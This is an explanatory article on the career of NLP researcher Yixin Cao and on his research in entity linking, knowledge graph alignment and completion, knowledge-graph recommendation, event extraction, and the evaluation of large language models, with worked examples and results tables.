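# Yixin Cao: career and research, from knowledge graphs at Tsinghua to language models at Fudan

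## Education, posts and collaborators

Yixin Cao (曹艺馨) is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2018, was then at three universities in Singapore, and has published from Fudan University in Shanghai since 2024. His early papers are about linking words in a text to entries in a database of facts. Most of his recent papers are about testing and training large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

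Cao has published many papers, nearly all with co-authors. In January 2026 his entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 90 conference papers, 11 journal articles and 94 preprints, many of them earlier versions of the same papers. In this field the first author usually did most of the work, and the last is often a senior researcher who guided it. The CV that Singapore Management University posted in January 2024 lists 56 papers. Cao is first author of 11, all from 2021 or earlier. After 2021 he is mostly second or third author, and since moving to Fudan he is often last. He is first author again on two preprints from April 2025, both about how to evaluate language models.

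### Facts in a graph, facts in a model

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Paris, capital of, France). If the graph also contains (Louvre, located in, Paris), a program can follow the links from the Louvre to Paris to France and infer that the museum is in France, even if nobody entered that fact.

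Most of what people know is in ordinary prose, though, and entering it by hand is impractical. Information extraction turns free text into structured records of entities, relations and events. From the sentence "The minister flew back to Paris, the French capital, on Tuesday", a good extractor should produce the triple above, and perhaps also an event record for the journey, with its traveller, destination and day.

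To compare things in a text with things in a graph, a computer needs both as numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, an entity or a relation, chosen so that similar items lie close together. In a made-up example with two numbers per item, Paris is (0.9, 0.1), Berlin is (0.8, 0.2) and bread is (0.1, 0.9), so Paris is about 0.14 from Berlin and about 1.13 from bread. Real systems use hundreds of numbers per item and learn them from data.

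A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it will assign a high probability to "Paris". The model stores this fact across billions of adjustable numbers rather than as an entry such as (Paris, capital of, France), so the fact is harder to look up, trace to its origin or correct than in a knowledge graph. A graph's facts are easy to inspect, but it contains only those that somebody put in, and it can't generate text.

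Much of Cao's work connects knowledge graphs and language models. According to a 2023 lecture notice from Renmin University of China, his talk *Trustworthy Natural Language Processing with Knowledge Guidance* started from experiments on ChatGPT and the use of LLMs as a source of knowledge for checking facts. In the abstract, he called some of the results "ridiculous". He proposed combining LLMs with knowledge graphs, which left him asking what type of knowledge is needed and what a knowledge graph is still for once LLMs exist.

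### Degrees and posts

Cao has a bachelor's degree in engineering from Nanchang University (2009) and a master's in engineering from Beijing Institute of Technology (2012), according to his CV from Singapore Management University. He completed his doctorate at Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology in 2018. He was first author of the oldest paper on the CV, from 2015, which deals with identifying the right entities in short texts using only a list of names.

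Cao's first post after his 2018 doctorate was as a research fellow with NExT++, a centre at the National University of Singapore. He then became a research assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore. His short biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, and Renmin University of China both list the posts in this order, but without dates. He must have held them before January 2022, when he became assistant professor of computer science at Singapore Management University's School of Computing and Information Systems.

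Cao may have moved to Nanyang some time around 2020, judging by his co-authors. Tat-Seng Chua of the National University of Singapore co-wrote 12 of the 15 papers on the CV from 2019 and 2020, but only two of the six from 2021. This is only a rough guess, because papers appear months after the work and co-authors often stay in touch.

### The move to Fudan

The move to Shanghai is easier to date. Cao changed affiliation between January and October 2024. His CV still listed the Singapore post as current in January, and by October *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for the models that score language models' answers, gave his affiliation as Fudan University.

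Cao's co-authors suggest that he joined Fudan around the middle of 2024. In February 2024, Jiahao Ying, Cao and others released a preprint on updating test sets automatically, with no senior Fudan staff among its authors. When the work appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, Xuanjing Huang of Fudan had joined the list. Huang also co-wrote a July 2024 preprint with Cao, and Yu-Gang Jiang, also of Fudan, co-wrote another with him that month. The evidence is weak because Cao had already written a paper with Jiang in 2022 and given an invited lecture at Fudan in 2023, before he worked there.

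These sources do not establish his rank at Fudan. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era* (Cao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) lists Cao as corresponding author with a Fudan e-mail address, but does not give his title or department. Liu and colleagues don't give them either, so the two papers support only "at Fudan University". The CV, the Renmin notice and the Underline biography all call him an "assistant professor", but they describe his years in Singapore. He is last author on several papers whose first authors are at Fudan, which is consistent with leading a group but is not evidence that he is a professor.

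Some public profiles are out of date. His Underline biography and dblp entry still list him in Singapore, although the Underline page includes talks from late 2024 and the dblp entry runs to January 2026. His papers are a better guide to his current employer.

### The people he works with

The 2025 survey has 27 authors from nine institutions, and 22 of them are at Tsinghua, Fudan or one of the three Singapore universities where Cao worked.

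Cao's oldest collaboration is with Juanzi Li at Tsinghua. She is a co-author of 17 of the 56 papers on his CV, including all five that he wrote as first author up to 2018. Lei Hou, also at Tsinghua, is on 11 of the 17. This record suggests that Li supervised Cao's thesis but doesn't prove it, and the CV doesn't name a supervisor. The collaboration continued after both of his moves. Li and Hou are the last two authors on RM-Bench and on a follow-up preprint from January 2025, both with Yantao Liu as first author.

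Tat-Seng Chua is the most frequent co-author on the CV, with 20 papers. In 2019 and 2020 much of this work used knowledge graphs to recommend products, on the idea that facts about an item help to predict who will like it. Xiang Wang was often the first author, as on *KGAT* (2019), where Cao is third. Other papers with Chua range from video search to what people on social media wear, and six appeared in 2023, long after Cao had left the National University of Singapore. Chua and Li are both co-authors on a few of the 20, including a 2019 paper, with Cao as first author, on matching the entries of two knowledge graphs, a subject he had brought with him from Tsinghua.

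Cao's CV lists four papers with Aixin Sun of Nanyang, all about events or information extraction. Although Cao worked at Nanyang before 2022, the first of these papers dates from May 2022, when he was already at Singapore Management University. Yubo Ma is first author of three and Xinze Li of the fourth, and both are also at Nanyang. The same people have since moved on to LLMs, with papers on long documents, tools for scientific reasoning and, in January 2026, the memory of agents that work with images and text.

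Cao's two senior collaborators at Fudan are Xuanjing Huang and Yu-Gang Jiang. Huang is a professor in the School of Computer Science and heads the Fudan NLP Lab, which works on natural language processing and LLMs. Jiang is a professor with FVL, a research group whose prize-winning 2025 project was on perception across several kinds of input. Both co-wrote the 2025 survey and *EvoWiki* (2025), which tests how well LLMs handle facts that change. Wei Tang is the first author of *EvoWiki* and Cao the second. Cao has also written with other staff of the Fudan NLP Lab, though co-authorship does not make him a member. The lab lists Xipeng Qiu and Qi Zhang as professors and Tao Gui as a pre-tenured associate professor. All three, with Huang and Cao, are among the many authors of a 2025 paper, led by Shihan Dou as first author, on a system for running and checking code that LLMs write.

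Cao has also written repeatedly with two researchers in the United States. Heng Ji, now at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, co-wrote the 2015 paper, the 2025 survey and two papers in between. Lifu Huang, now at the University of California, Davis, first co-wrote a paper with Cao in 2017.

One of the junior co-authors, Ying, is certainly a doctoral student of Cao's. He is a doctoral candidate at Singapore Management University and names Cao and Qianru Sun as his supervisors. Cao co-wrote all seven papers on Ying's page. One is from 2025, so the supervision seems to have continued after Cao left for Shanghai.

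The other collaborators can safely be described only as co-authors. Yantao Liu, Shibo Hong and Haiyuan Liang are at Fudan and worked on the survey. Liu also led RM-Bench, and Hong led a 2025 preprint on automatic scoring with Cao as last author. Changyi Xiao has written several papers on predicting missing facts in knowledge graphs, two of them with Cao as the only other author, and recently turned to methods for training LLMs. Meiqi Chen (cause and effect between events), Kai Xiong (reasoning) and Tao He (knowledge graphs and dialogue) have also each written several papers with Cao.

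### Grants, teaching and service

Cao was principal investigator on two 2022 grants for work on events. The larger, S$280,000 from a fund that Nanyang Technological University runs with the AI company SenseTime, was for a knowledge graph of events drawn from both text and images. A paper on such a graph came out in May 2022, with Yubo Ma as first author and Cao fourth of eleven. The other grant, S$100,000 awarded internally at Singapore Management University under the Ministry of Education's Tier 1 scheme, was for extracting events from whole documents.

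He taught undergraduates general courses there in computational thinking and web application development. His courses for working professionals were closer to his research, one on natural language processing for smart assistants and one on prompt engineering (wording instructions to an LLM). He also taught two research-project courses for postgraduates.

Most of Cao's conference work has been for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main annual meeting. He has been an area chair for ACL since 2022, overseeing the reviews in one subject area, and in 2022 he was also senior area chair for AACL, the association's Asia-Pacific conference. In 2023 he was local chair for WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. His CV also lists a session chair role at EMNLP, another large conference in the field, and invited lectures at Tsinghua, Renmin and the University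 of Science and Technology of China, among others.

In 2024 Cao edited the ACL volume of system demonstrations with Yang Feng and Deyi Xiong. That year he and seven others also edited the proceedings of a workshop on bridging neural and symbolic methods (combining networks that learn from data with explicit structures such as knowledge graphs). Tiansi Dong, the first editor listed, had written a paper with Cao in 2018. In 2025 Cao was one of 14 editors for a similar workshop on LLMs and structure.

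### Other people called Yixin Cao

Searches for these papers will also turn up namesakes. The dblp database lists this Cao as "Yixin Cao 0002". Others whose names are spelled the same way in Latin letters are at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, Hebei University of Technology and an insurance technology company in Shanghai.

The entry "Yixin Cao 0006", at Fudan's School of Computer Science, could be a different person, or the same one entered twice after the move. Its department and papers therefore can't safely be attributed to this Cao. RM-Bench and the 2025 survey are both listed under 0002, even though that entry gives a Singapore affiliation. Co-authors are a more reliable check than the university. A paper with Juanzi Li, Tat-Seng Chua or Aixin Sun is very probably his.

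## Linking text to knowledge graphs and filling their gaps

### One name, several meanings

Cao's early papers deal with entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge graph. One name can stand for several things. "England" may mean the country, its football team or its cricket team, and a program that picks the wrong one will attach the facts in the text to the wrong entry. Researchers call a name in a text a mention, and the entries it might refer to are its candidates.

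In *Bridge Text and Knowledge by Learning Multi-Prototype Entity Mention Embedding*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2017) gave each mention several embeddings, one for each entity it can refer to. A single embedding for "England" would blend its cricket, football and geographical meanings. They trained the embeddings on Wikipedia, where hyperlinks show which entity a writer meant. Words, mentions and entities share one space, so a program can measure how close the words around "England" are to each of its meanings. Using these embeddings, they reported a state-of-the-art result on an entity linking benchmark.

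In his *Research Statement* (2023), Cao calls himself one of the earliest researchers to model knowledge graphs and text jointly. Ikuya Yamada and colleagues published joint embeddings of words and entities for the same task before he did, in 2016. The 2017 paper's addition seems to be the separate embedding for each meaning.

In *Neural Collective Entity Linking*, Cao, Hou and colleagues (2018) used these embeddings in a system called NCEL, which links the names in a text to entities that are consistent with each other. Their example is a newspaper sentence about a player called Hussain, "considered surplus to England's one-day requirements", who scored 158 as Essex reached 372. A reader can tell that the sport is cricket from the names England and Essex, but not from words like "surplus" and "requirements". Cao is first author of both papers.

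NCEL takes a text with the mentions already marked. For each mention it looks up candidates in a dictionary and keeps the ten that the name most often refers to. It describes each candidate with numbers: how often the name has that meaning, how similar the spelling is, and how well the candidate's embedding fits the surrounding words. It then links the candidate to the candidates of the three mentions before and the three after, and the similarity of their embeddings sets the strength of each link. A graph convolutional network (GCN), which updates each node of a graph from its neighbours, passes the descriptions along these links. One step is

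h′ = σ(A h W)

where h holds the descriptions, A the link strengths (scaled so that each candidate's add up to one), W a set of weights learned in training, and σ turns negative numbers into zero. After three such steps NCEL outputs a probability for each candidate.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Without the neighbouring names, the model gave the country a probability of 0.42 and the cricket team 0.20. For one of the neighbouring names, it gave Essex County Cricket Club 0.97. Suppose that the cricketer Nasser Hussain, another neighbour, has a score of 0.60, and that he and the club each have a similarity of 0.8 to the cricket team and 0.3 to the country. Adding the neighbours' scores, multiplied by similarity, gives the cricket team 0.20 + 0.8 × (0.97 + 0.60) = 1.46 and the country 0.42 + 0.3 × (0.97 + 0.60) = 0.89, so the cricket team now ranks first. The real network uses long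 lists of numbers with learned weights, and it gave the cricket team 0.72 and the country 0.23.

Cao and colleagues trained NCEL on 50,000 Wikipedia articles and tested it on other texts. Its average F1, a score lowered by both wrong and missed links, was 0.84 on four standard test sets, against 0.81 for the best earlier systems. The lead came entirely from the two small sets, which have 248 and 699 mentions. On the other two, with more than 4,000 mentions each, NCEL scored 0.79 and 0.80, while the best earlier systems scored 0.80 on both. The neighbouring names helped most on a harder set, in which no single meaning of a name dominates, raising precision from 0.81 to 0.86.

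Another claim for the paper is that it presents the first unified neural model for collective entity linking. This is doubtful, because Octavian-Eugen Ganea and Thomas Hofmann had published a neural model in 2017 that links the mentions in a text jointly, and it is one of NCEL's baselines. In his research statement, Cao makes the narrower claim that his team was the first to use a GCN for this purpose. That is more plausible, because none of the rival systems in the 2018 paper uses one, though a list of baselines can't prove it.

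### Matching the entries of two graphs

Entity linking needs only one knowledge graph, but there are many, and each has facts the others lack. Merging two of them requires entity alignment, which means finding the entries in each that stand for the same thing. The usual approach starts from known pairs, called seeds, and assumes that matching entries have similar neighbours.

*Multi-Channel Graph Neural Network for Entity Alignment* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses Jilin City in China to show how this assumption fails. The graph from the English Wikipedia lacks the city's dialect, while the Chinese one has the dialect and the mayor, Liu Fei. As a result, the Chinese entry for the city can look more like the English entry for Jilin province than the English entry for the city.

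Their system, MuGNN, starts by filling in missing links. A rule miner called AMIE+ searches each graph for rules, such as that a city has the dialect of its province. MuGNN transfers each rule to the other graph if the rule's relations have known counterparts there. It then adds every fact that the rules imply but the graph lacks. For example, it infers (Jilin City, dialect, Northeastern Mandarin) from (Jilin City, province, Jilin) and (Jilin, dialect, Northeastern Mandarin), and adds it to the English graph.

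The mayor needs the opposite treatment because he is in only one of the graphs. MuGNN computes each entity's embedding from its neighbours in two parallel channels. One gives more weight to the neighbours that are most informative within the graph. The other compares the relation on each link with the most similar relation in the other graph, so a link whose relation has no close match counts for little. This method is rather crude because the weight depends only on the relation, so the link to Liu Fei keeps its weight if the English graph records mayors for other cities.

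MuGNN averages the two channels. Training then pulls the embeddings of seed pairs together and pushes those of non-matching entities apart. For each remaining entity, MuGNN ranks the entities in the other graph, nearest first. The table gives Hits@1, the percentage of test entities whose true match ranked first. AlignEA was the strongest earlier system in the comparison. The middle column shows MuGNN without the known pairs of relations, and therefore without rules carried over from the other graph.

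| Graphs | AlignEA | MuGNN without relation pairs | MuGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, Chinese and English | 47.2 | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| DBpedia, Japanese and English | 44.8 | 48.7 | 50.1 |
| DBpedia, French and English | 48.1 | 49.6 | 49.5 |
| DBpedia and Wikidata | 56.6 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| DBpedia and YAGO | 63.3 | 73.0 | 74.1 |

The average gain over AlignEA is 4.9 points. Only about 1.3 of these depend on the relation pairs and the rules carried over with them, so most of the improvement must come from the rest of the design. When Cao and colleagues removed the channels one at a time, performance fell more without the channel that compares the graphs than without the other.

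The four rules transferred from YAGO to DBpedia produced 92,923 new triples, but 92,743 of them came from a single rule, that a person's team is also their affiliation. The rule is true, but the facts it added hardly help to tell two people apart.

MuGNN aligns two knowledge graphs at a time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier method that could align more than two, and in *Aligning Multiple Knowledge Graphs in a Single Pass* they proposed one that places all the graphs in a common space.

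### Recommending through a graph

Computing an embedding from weighted neighbours also works for recommending products. *KGAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), on which Cao was third author, joins a knowledge graph about books, music or local businesses to a record of who had used what. In the joined graph, a reader, a novel and its author are all nodes, and "this user read this book" is another triple. The model uses this graph to score how likely a user is to take up an item.

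Not every neighbour is equally useful. That a novel is in English says little about who will like it, while its author may say a lot. For a triple (h, r, t), KGAT therefore computes how much the head h should take from the tail t:

(W_r e_t)ᵀ tanh(W_r e_h + e_r)

Here e_h, e_t and e_r are the embeddings of the head, the tail and the relation r. W_r is a matrix, a table of numbers that the model learns separately for each relation. Multiplying an entity's embedding by W_r brings out the features that matter for that relation. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The raised ᵀ stands for an inner product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. Training also pushes W_r e_h + e_r towards W_r e_t for true triples, so the weight tends to be large when W_r e_t is close to W_r e_h + e_r.

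KGAT then uses the softmax function to turn the weights of h's neighbours into shares that add up to one. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each weight and divides each result by their total. The neighbourhood's embedding is the sum of the tails' embeddings, each multiplied by its share.

In a made-up example, a book is linked by the same relation to two neighbours with embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). W_r leaves vectors unchanged, and e_h + e_r is (1, 0). Then tanh gives (0.76, 0), and the neighbours' raw weights are 0.69 and 0.08, which normalize to 0.65 and 0.35. The neighbourhood's embedding is 0.65 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.35 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.62, 0.38), which is closer to the first neighbour than a plain average would be.

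KGAT updates the book's embedding by combining it with this list. It adds the two together and also multiplies them number by number, then passes each result through learned weights and sums the outputs. Three rounds let information travel three links, which is enough to get from a reader to a book, to its author and to another book by the same author. To score a book for a reader, KGAT joins each one's embeddings from all the rounds end to end and takes the inner product of the two resulting vectors.

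Wang and colleagues hid a fifth of each user's history and measured recall@20, the share of the hidden items that appeared in the model's top 20 suggestions.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Triples in the knowledge graph | Best rival | KGAT | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-book | 70,679 | 24,915 | 2,557,746 | 0.137 | 0.149 | 9% |
| Last-FM (music) | 23,566 | 48,123 | 464,567 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 5% |
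| Yelp2018 (businesses) | 45,919 | 45,538 | 1,853,704 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 7% |

These gains are relative. On Amazon-book, KGAT found 14.9% of the hidden books, compared with 13.7% for the best rival. The attention weight, which gives the method its name, accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. With one round, recall was 13.77% with equal weights and 13.93% with attention. Using three rounds raised it to 14.89%.

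Attention is also supposed to explain the recommendations. For one randomly chosen user, the strongest path to *The Last Colony* ran through *Old Man's War* and John Scalzi, who wrote both. This is a sensible reason for the recommendation, but it is only one example. Another path for the same user ran through "original language: English", which Wang and colleagues admitted was too general to explain anything.

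Cao was first author of *Unifying Knowledge Graph Learning and Recommendation* (2019), whose model, KTUP, trains one set of item embeddings both to recommend items and to predict missing facts about them. Wang and colleagues objected that such methods use longer chains of links only indirectly. They didn't include KTUP in their experiments, so KGAT's results don't show which model is better. The CV from Singapore Management University lists two more papers on recommendation with knowledge graphs, both with Wang as first author. *Explainable Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs for Recommendation* (2019) uses paths through the graph, and a 2020 paper uses the graph to choose the negative examples that a recommender trains on.

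### Can the missing facts be inferred at all?

KTUP and MuGNN both involve knowledge graph completion, which means predicting missing facts. In the standard test, researchers hide some triples, usually chosen at random, give the model a query such as (Paris, capital of, ?) and check how high it ranks the right answer among all the entities.

In *Are Missing Links Predictable?*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2021) pointed out that choosing test questions at random produces some that nobody could answer. In one widely used benchmark, a model has to infer that a man called David is located in Florida from the facts that he was born in Atlanta and is American. Other questions are answerable but pointless, such as naming a month to travel to Zurich when the training data already contain the other eleven. A low score on such a test may therefore result from problems with the model or with the questions.

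Cao, the first author, and his colleagues built InferWiki, a dataset in which every test fact should follow from facts in the training data. They ran the rule miner AnyBURL on 8.6 million triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and kept 168,996 rules. One such rule is that if x is married to y and x is the father of z, then y is the mother of z. They then looked for matches to the rules in a smaller set of 1.3 million triples, put the facts on the "if" side into the training data and held back the conclusions for testing. They also replaced some training facts with others that imply them, which lengthened the chains of reasoning to as many as nine links.

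A rule can produce a false conclusion, as the rule about mothers does for stepmothers. Wikidata didn't contain 4,053 of the conclusions, so people labelled these triples as true, false or unknown. "Unknown" means the fact is wrong but nothing in the training data rules it out. Annotators who checked a sample of 300 labels agreed with 84.3% of them.

The guarantee that the hidden facts can be inferred is weak. The rules needed a confidence of only 0.1, so some of them fail about nine times out of ten. A smaller version, InferWiki16k, keeps only the true facts whose chains have a confidence of at least 0.6.

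Cao and colleagues ran seven existing models. On the larger version, TransE, an early embedding model, ranked the right answer first 12.9% of the time. ConvE, the best of the embedding models, did so 47.5% of the time, and AnyBURL 55.9%, though AnyBURL had an advantage because its rules had shaped the dataset. Some models struggled even with symmetric relations, such as sibling (if a is b's sibling, then b is a's sibling). TransE never ranked the right answer first on these, because it is designed to make head + relation = tail. For this to hold in both directions, the relation must be zero and the two siblings must have the same embedding. ComplEx and RotatE can represent symmetry in principle, but they ranked the right answer first only 13% and 19% of the time.

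Models were also poor at identifying triples whose truth couldn't be determined. On the smaller version, ConvE sorted triples into true and false with 89.7% accuracy, but this fell to 80.3% when "unknown" was added as a third option. Some drop was likely because three options are harder than two. A more serious problem was that the results depended heavily on the cut-off scores the researchers set between the labels.

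Cao and colleagues applied their rules to CoDEx, another benchmark, and could support only 7,050 of its 20,622 held-back facts. Nearly all the models did better on those facts than on the full test, so the questions were part of the cause of the old poor scores. The results on InferWiki suggest that the models were also part of the cause.

Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, thought that InferWiki did not go far enough. They objected that a model can learn a rule only from cases where both the premise and the conclusion hold, whereas InferWiki puts premises in the training set and conclusions in the test set. The objection is right in principle, but the larger version of InferWiki has 782,243 training triples and holds back only 15,494 true ones, so many conclusions probably serve as premises elsewhere and stay in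 the training data.

Their other objection is that the false examples don't catch a model that has learned too broad a rule, such as that every parent is a mother. They describe these examples as random swaps of one entity for another, filtered by people. That description leaves out the false conclusions that came from InferWiki's own rules, which are exactly the kind of mistake an overly broad rule produces. Still, all the systems Liu and colleagues tested did much worse on their stricter benchmarks than on the standard ones. Easy wrong answers remained a concern in 2024, when *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* proposed ranking the right answer only against entities of a fitting type.

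### Right answers for bad reasons

A model can also predict a missing fact correctly for a bad reason. Multi-hop reasoning models answer a query by following links through the graph, and the path they take serves as the explanation. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked whether these paths made sense. According to the acknowledgements, Xin Lv had the main idea and wrote the code, while Cao took part in most of the discussions and made major revisions.

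One model correctly predicted that Chuck Connors died of natural causes, using a path through Los Angeles. But where people are born or die doesn't explain how they die. The path worked because natural causes are the most common answer. When the researchers labelled paths by hand, they judged more than 60% unreasonable.

To score models automatically, they collected about 16 million paths of up to three links from a graph of 15,817 entities and reduced each path to its sequence of relations, which left 96,019 patterns. Annotators rated 102,694 real paths, covering the 15,458 patterns that looked most promising, as reasonable (1), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). The other patterns all got the same low score, based on samples. A model's overall score is the share of test facts for which it finds any path, multiplied by the average rating of its best paths. NeuralLP had a high average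 rating of 80.4 out of 100, but it scored only 8.2 overall because it found paths for just 10.2% of the facts.

The best multi-hop model, a version of RuleGuider, scored 30.6, which is 51.7% below the 63.4 that a model would score by always picking the best available path. AnyBURL scored higher, at 38.0. Its rules had also determined which patterns the annotators rated, which might have biased the result, but it still led by 35.9 to 30.1 when people rated a sample of each model's paths directly. The maximum of 63.4 is also low. Lv and colleagues chose their test facts at random, so many of them probably have no sensible path, a problem InferWiki was meant to fix.

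Cao describes the two 2021 papers as among the earliest to analyse systematically how reliable reasoning over knowledge graphs is. This overstates the novelty of the work on benchmarks, since Liu and colleagues cite papers from 2017 and 2020 on false examples that are too easy, and another from 2020 on test answers that leak into the training data. The claim is better supported for explanations, where Lv and colleagues found mainly case studies in earlier work. Both 2021 papers recommended building rules into the models, and Cao co-wrote a 2022 preprint, with Weijian Chen as first author, that tries to do this.

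## Extracting events from text and testing language models

### Filling every role in an event at once

To record an event in a knowledge graph, a program has to find the word that reports it, called the trigger, and then the people, places and things involved, called arguments. Each argument has a role, such as attacker or target. In *Prompt for Extraction?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented PAIE, a system that is given the trigger and looks for the arguments. Yubo Ma and Zehao Wang contributed equally, and Cao was the corresponding author.

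Many earlier systems used a separate question for each role, such as who won and where. This is slow, and the answer to one question can't help with the next. PAIE uses a single prompt with a slot for every role. For a meeting, the prompt is "Entity (and Entity) met with Entity (and Entity) at Place (and Place)".

One test sentence mentions a spokesman for "a meeting Saturday of Saddam and top-level officials", with "meeting" as the trigger. PAIE is built on BART, a language model with one half that reads text (the encoder) and another that normally writes it (the decoder). The sentence goes into the encoder and the prompt into the decoder, which also has access to the encoded sentence. Each slot therefore gets an embedding that reflects both the sentence and the other slots. From the embedding of slot k, PAIE works out how well each word would serve as the start of the answer and how well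 as the end. The score of the phrase from word i to word j is

score_k(i, j) = start_k(i) + end_k(j)

and the slot takes the phrase with the highest score. Suppose the first Entity slot gives "Saddam" 4.0 as a start and 3.5 as an end, and "officials" 2.0 and 2.5. "Saddam" then wins by 7.5 to 4.5. In the real system another Entity slot picked "officials". The other four slots should choose a special "no answer" position, since the sentence names no place and nobody else at the meeting.

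When two slots have the same role, it is unclear during training which slot should learn which answer. PAIE pairs slots with answers by minimizing the total distance between predicted and true positions. Without this step, it found Saddam but missed the officials. On average the step added only 0.7 points, and Ma and colleagues concede that the gain is not very robust.

The F1 scores in the table are for the larger version of PAIE and count an argument as correct only if both its words and its role are right. The times are for the whole test set, and the slower system uses a separate question for each role.

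| Dataset | Best rival | PAIE | Seconds, one question per role | Seconds, PAIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05 (single sentences) | 72.2 | 72.7 | 36.0 | 8.4 |
| RAMS (five-sentence passages) | 48.7 | 52.2 | 187.4 | 38.6 |
| WikiEvents (news articles) | 62.4 | 65.3 | 83.8 | 18.3 |

PAIE's lead on single sentences is tiny, so its advantage there is mostly speed. It helps more with longer texts. For arguments two sentences after the trigger, the smaller version scored 25.4 on RAMS against 12.2 for the best rival, though there were only 47 such arguments. On ACE05, the smaller version lost 2.0 points when separate prompts replaced the joint one, which is some evidence for the central idea of filling the slots together.

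The same line of work led to the 2022 event knowledge graph, which covers text and images. By Cao's count, it holds 990,123 kinds of event and 863 million particular events, with 934 million links between them.

### A small model first, a large one for the hard cases

PAIE learned from thousands of labelled examples, which people have to write. LLMs seemed to offer a way to avoid most of this work, because a user can put a few examples in the prompt and skip the training. In *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (2023), Ma, Cao (second author) and colleagues tested this on nine datasets of names, relations, events and arguments. They compared the LLMs with much smaller models, such as RoBERTa, that they had trained on a limited number of examples.

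The LLMs did better only when there were very few examples and very few possible labels. With hundreds of examples the small models were clearly better, probably because they can learn from all of them, while a prompt has room for only some. The LLMs were also slower: on one dataset of relations, OpenAI's Codex took about 152 seconds to process 500 sentences, while RoBERTa took 1.4 seconds.

A particular weakness of the LLMs was that they often labeled words that were not names or events. Most words in a text are neither, and the small models learned to rule these out with high confidence. But the LLMs did better on the cases where the small models had low confidence.

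Ma and colleagues therefore combined the two. The small model labels everything, and its first choice stands if the probability it assigns to that label is above a threshold. Otherwise, the LLM gets a multiple-choice question with the small model's top three labels and "none" as the options. In one example, the LLM had to classify "The New Yorker" in a sentence about a writer covering the 2004 US election. The options were a broadcast programme, a piece of written art, a media organisation or no entity at all. The LLM chose the media organisation, and its explanation used the fact that The New Yorker is a magazine, which isn't in the sentence.

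With InstructGPT as the large model, this raised F1 by 2.4 points on average. Sending only 0.5% to 10% of the cases to the LLM cut the time and money by 80% to 90% compared with using it for everything. On the hard cases alone, GPT-4 improved F1 by 9 to 27 points across three datasets. InstructGPT improved it on two of them but lowered it by 3 points on the third, which was about names. The small model's filtering was essential. In a version without examples in the prompt, F1 on ACE05 fell from 66.5 to 5.4 when GPT-4 handled every case.

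These models are now old. GPT-4, for example, was the March 2023 version. The researchers also did not train any of the LLMs specifically for extraction, so the conclusion in the title can't be assumed to hold for current models. The argument for sending only doubtful items to an expensive model may hold for longer, because it depends on price as well as performance.

### What Cao wanted from language models

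Two documents from 2023 give Cao's own views most directly. In the abstract of his March talk at Renmin University of China, he asked "who watches the super-powerful LLMs", referring to the "ridiculous" results that led him to propose adding knowledge graphs.

In his research statement of December 2023, Cao listed three problems with LLMs: it is unclear how they work, they make up facts (hallucination), and they reason poorly. To understand them better, he wanted to automate their evaluation and interpret what happens inside them. To address hallucination, he wanted to use stored knowledge as an external memory for checking and correcting their output. To improve their reasoning, he wanted to combine them with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. He argued that neural networks learn well from large amounts of data but are hard to inspect, while rules are rigorous but generalize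 badly.

He also said he had tried to turn knowledge graphs into training tasks for language models, but came to think this went against how such models improve, which is through easier tasks, more parameters and more data. He began supplying knowledge in the prompt instead. This change may help explain why so much of his later work tests models that other people built.

Cao seems to have used "trustworthy" to mean that a model gets its facts right and reasons in a way people can check. He applied the same standard to knowledge graph completion, where his benchmarks tested whether a model's reasoning made sense. Neither document discusses misuse or the loss of human control.

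### A language model as examiner

The questions in a fixed benchmark may leak into an LLM's training data, and a program can't easily mark open-ended answers. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* that a strong LLM should both write the questions and mark the answers. Yushi Bai and Jiahao Ying contributed equally, and Cao was third author.

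They had first tried using GPT-4 only to grade answers to existing questions, but 18 of its 100 judgments were wrong, which they attributed to gaps in its knowledge. A model that writes its own questions can avoid those gaps, and when experts checked GPT-4's answers to 100 of its own questions, they found them all correct.

GPT-4 wrote ten questions in each of 1,000 subject areas. About a fifth were factual, such as which organisation publishes the *World Economic Outlook*. The rest needed explanation or analysis, such as the effects of divorce on children. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 and also compared answers in pairs. In the paired comparisons, it agreed with human judges 85% of the time, compared with 53% for the best older automatic measure.

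The examiner could also ask a follow-up when an answer was right. Flan-T5, a Google model, correctly named silicon as the main material in semiconductor devices. When GPT-4 then asked about silicon's advantages, Flan-T5 replied that it is nonrenewable and the most abundant element on Earth, which is wrong and doesn't answer the question. The first answer could have been a memorised association. With five examples in its prompt, LLaMA-65B got full marks on 63% of the original questions, but on only 53% of the follow-ups to questions answered well.

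The test was too easy for the best models from the start. ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of the questions and Vicuna-13B on 96.5%. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B with further training on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT, and LLaMA-13B itself got full marks on only 54%. Bai and colleagues concluded that the extra training had done more to teach the model how to answer than to add knowledge.

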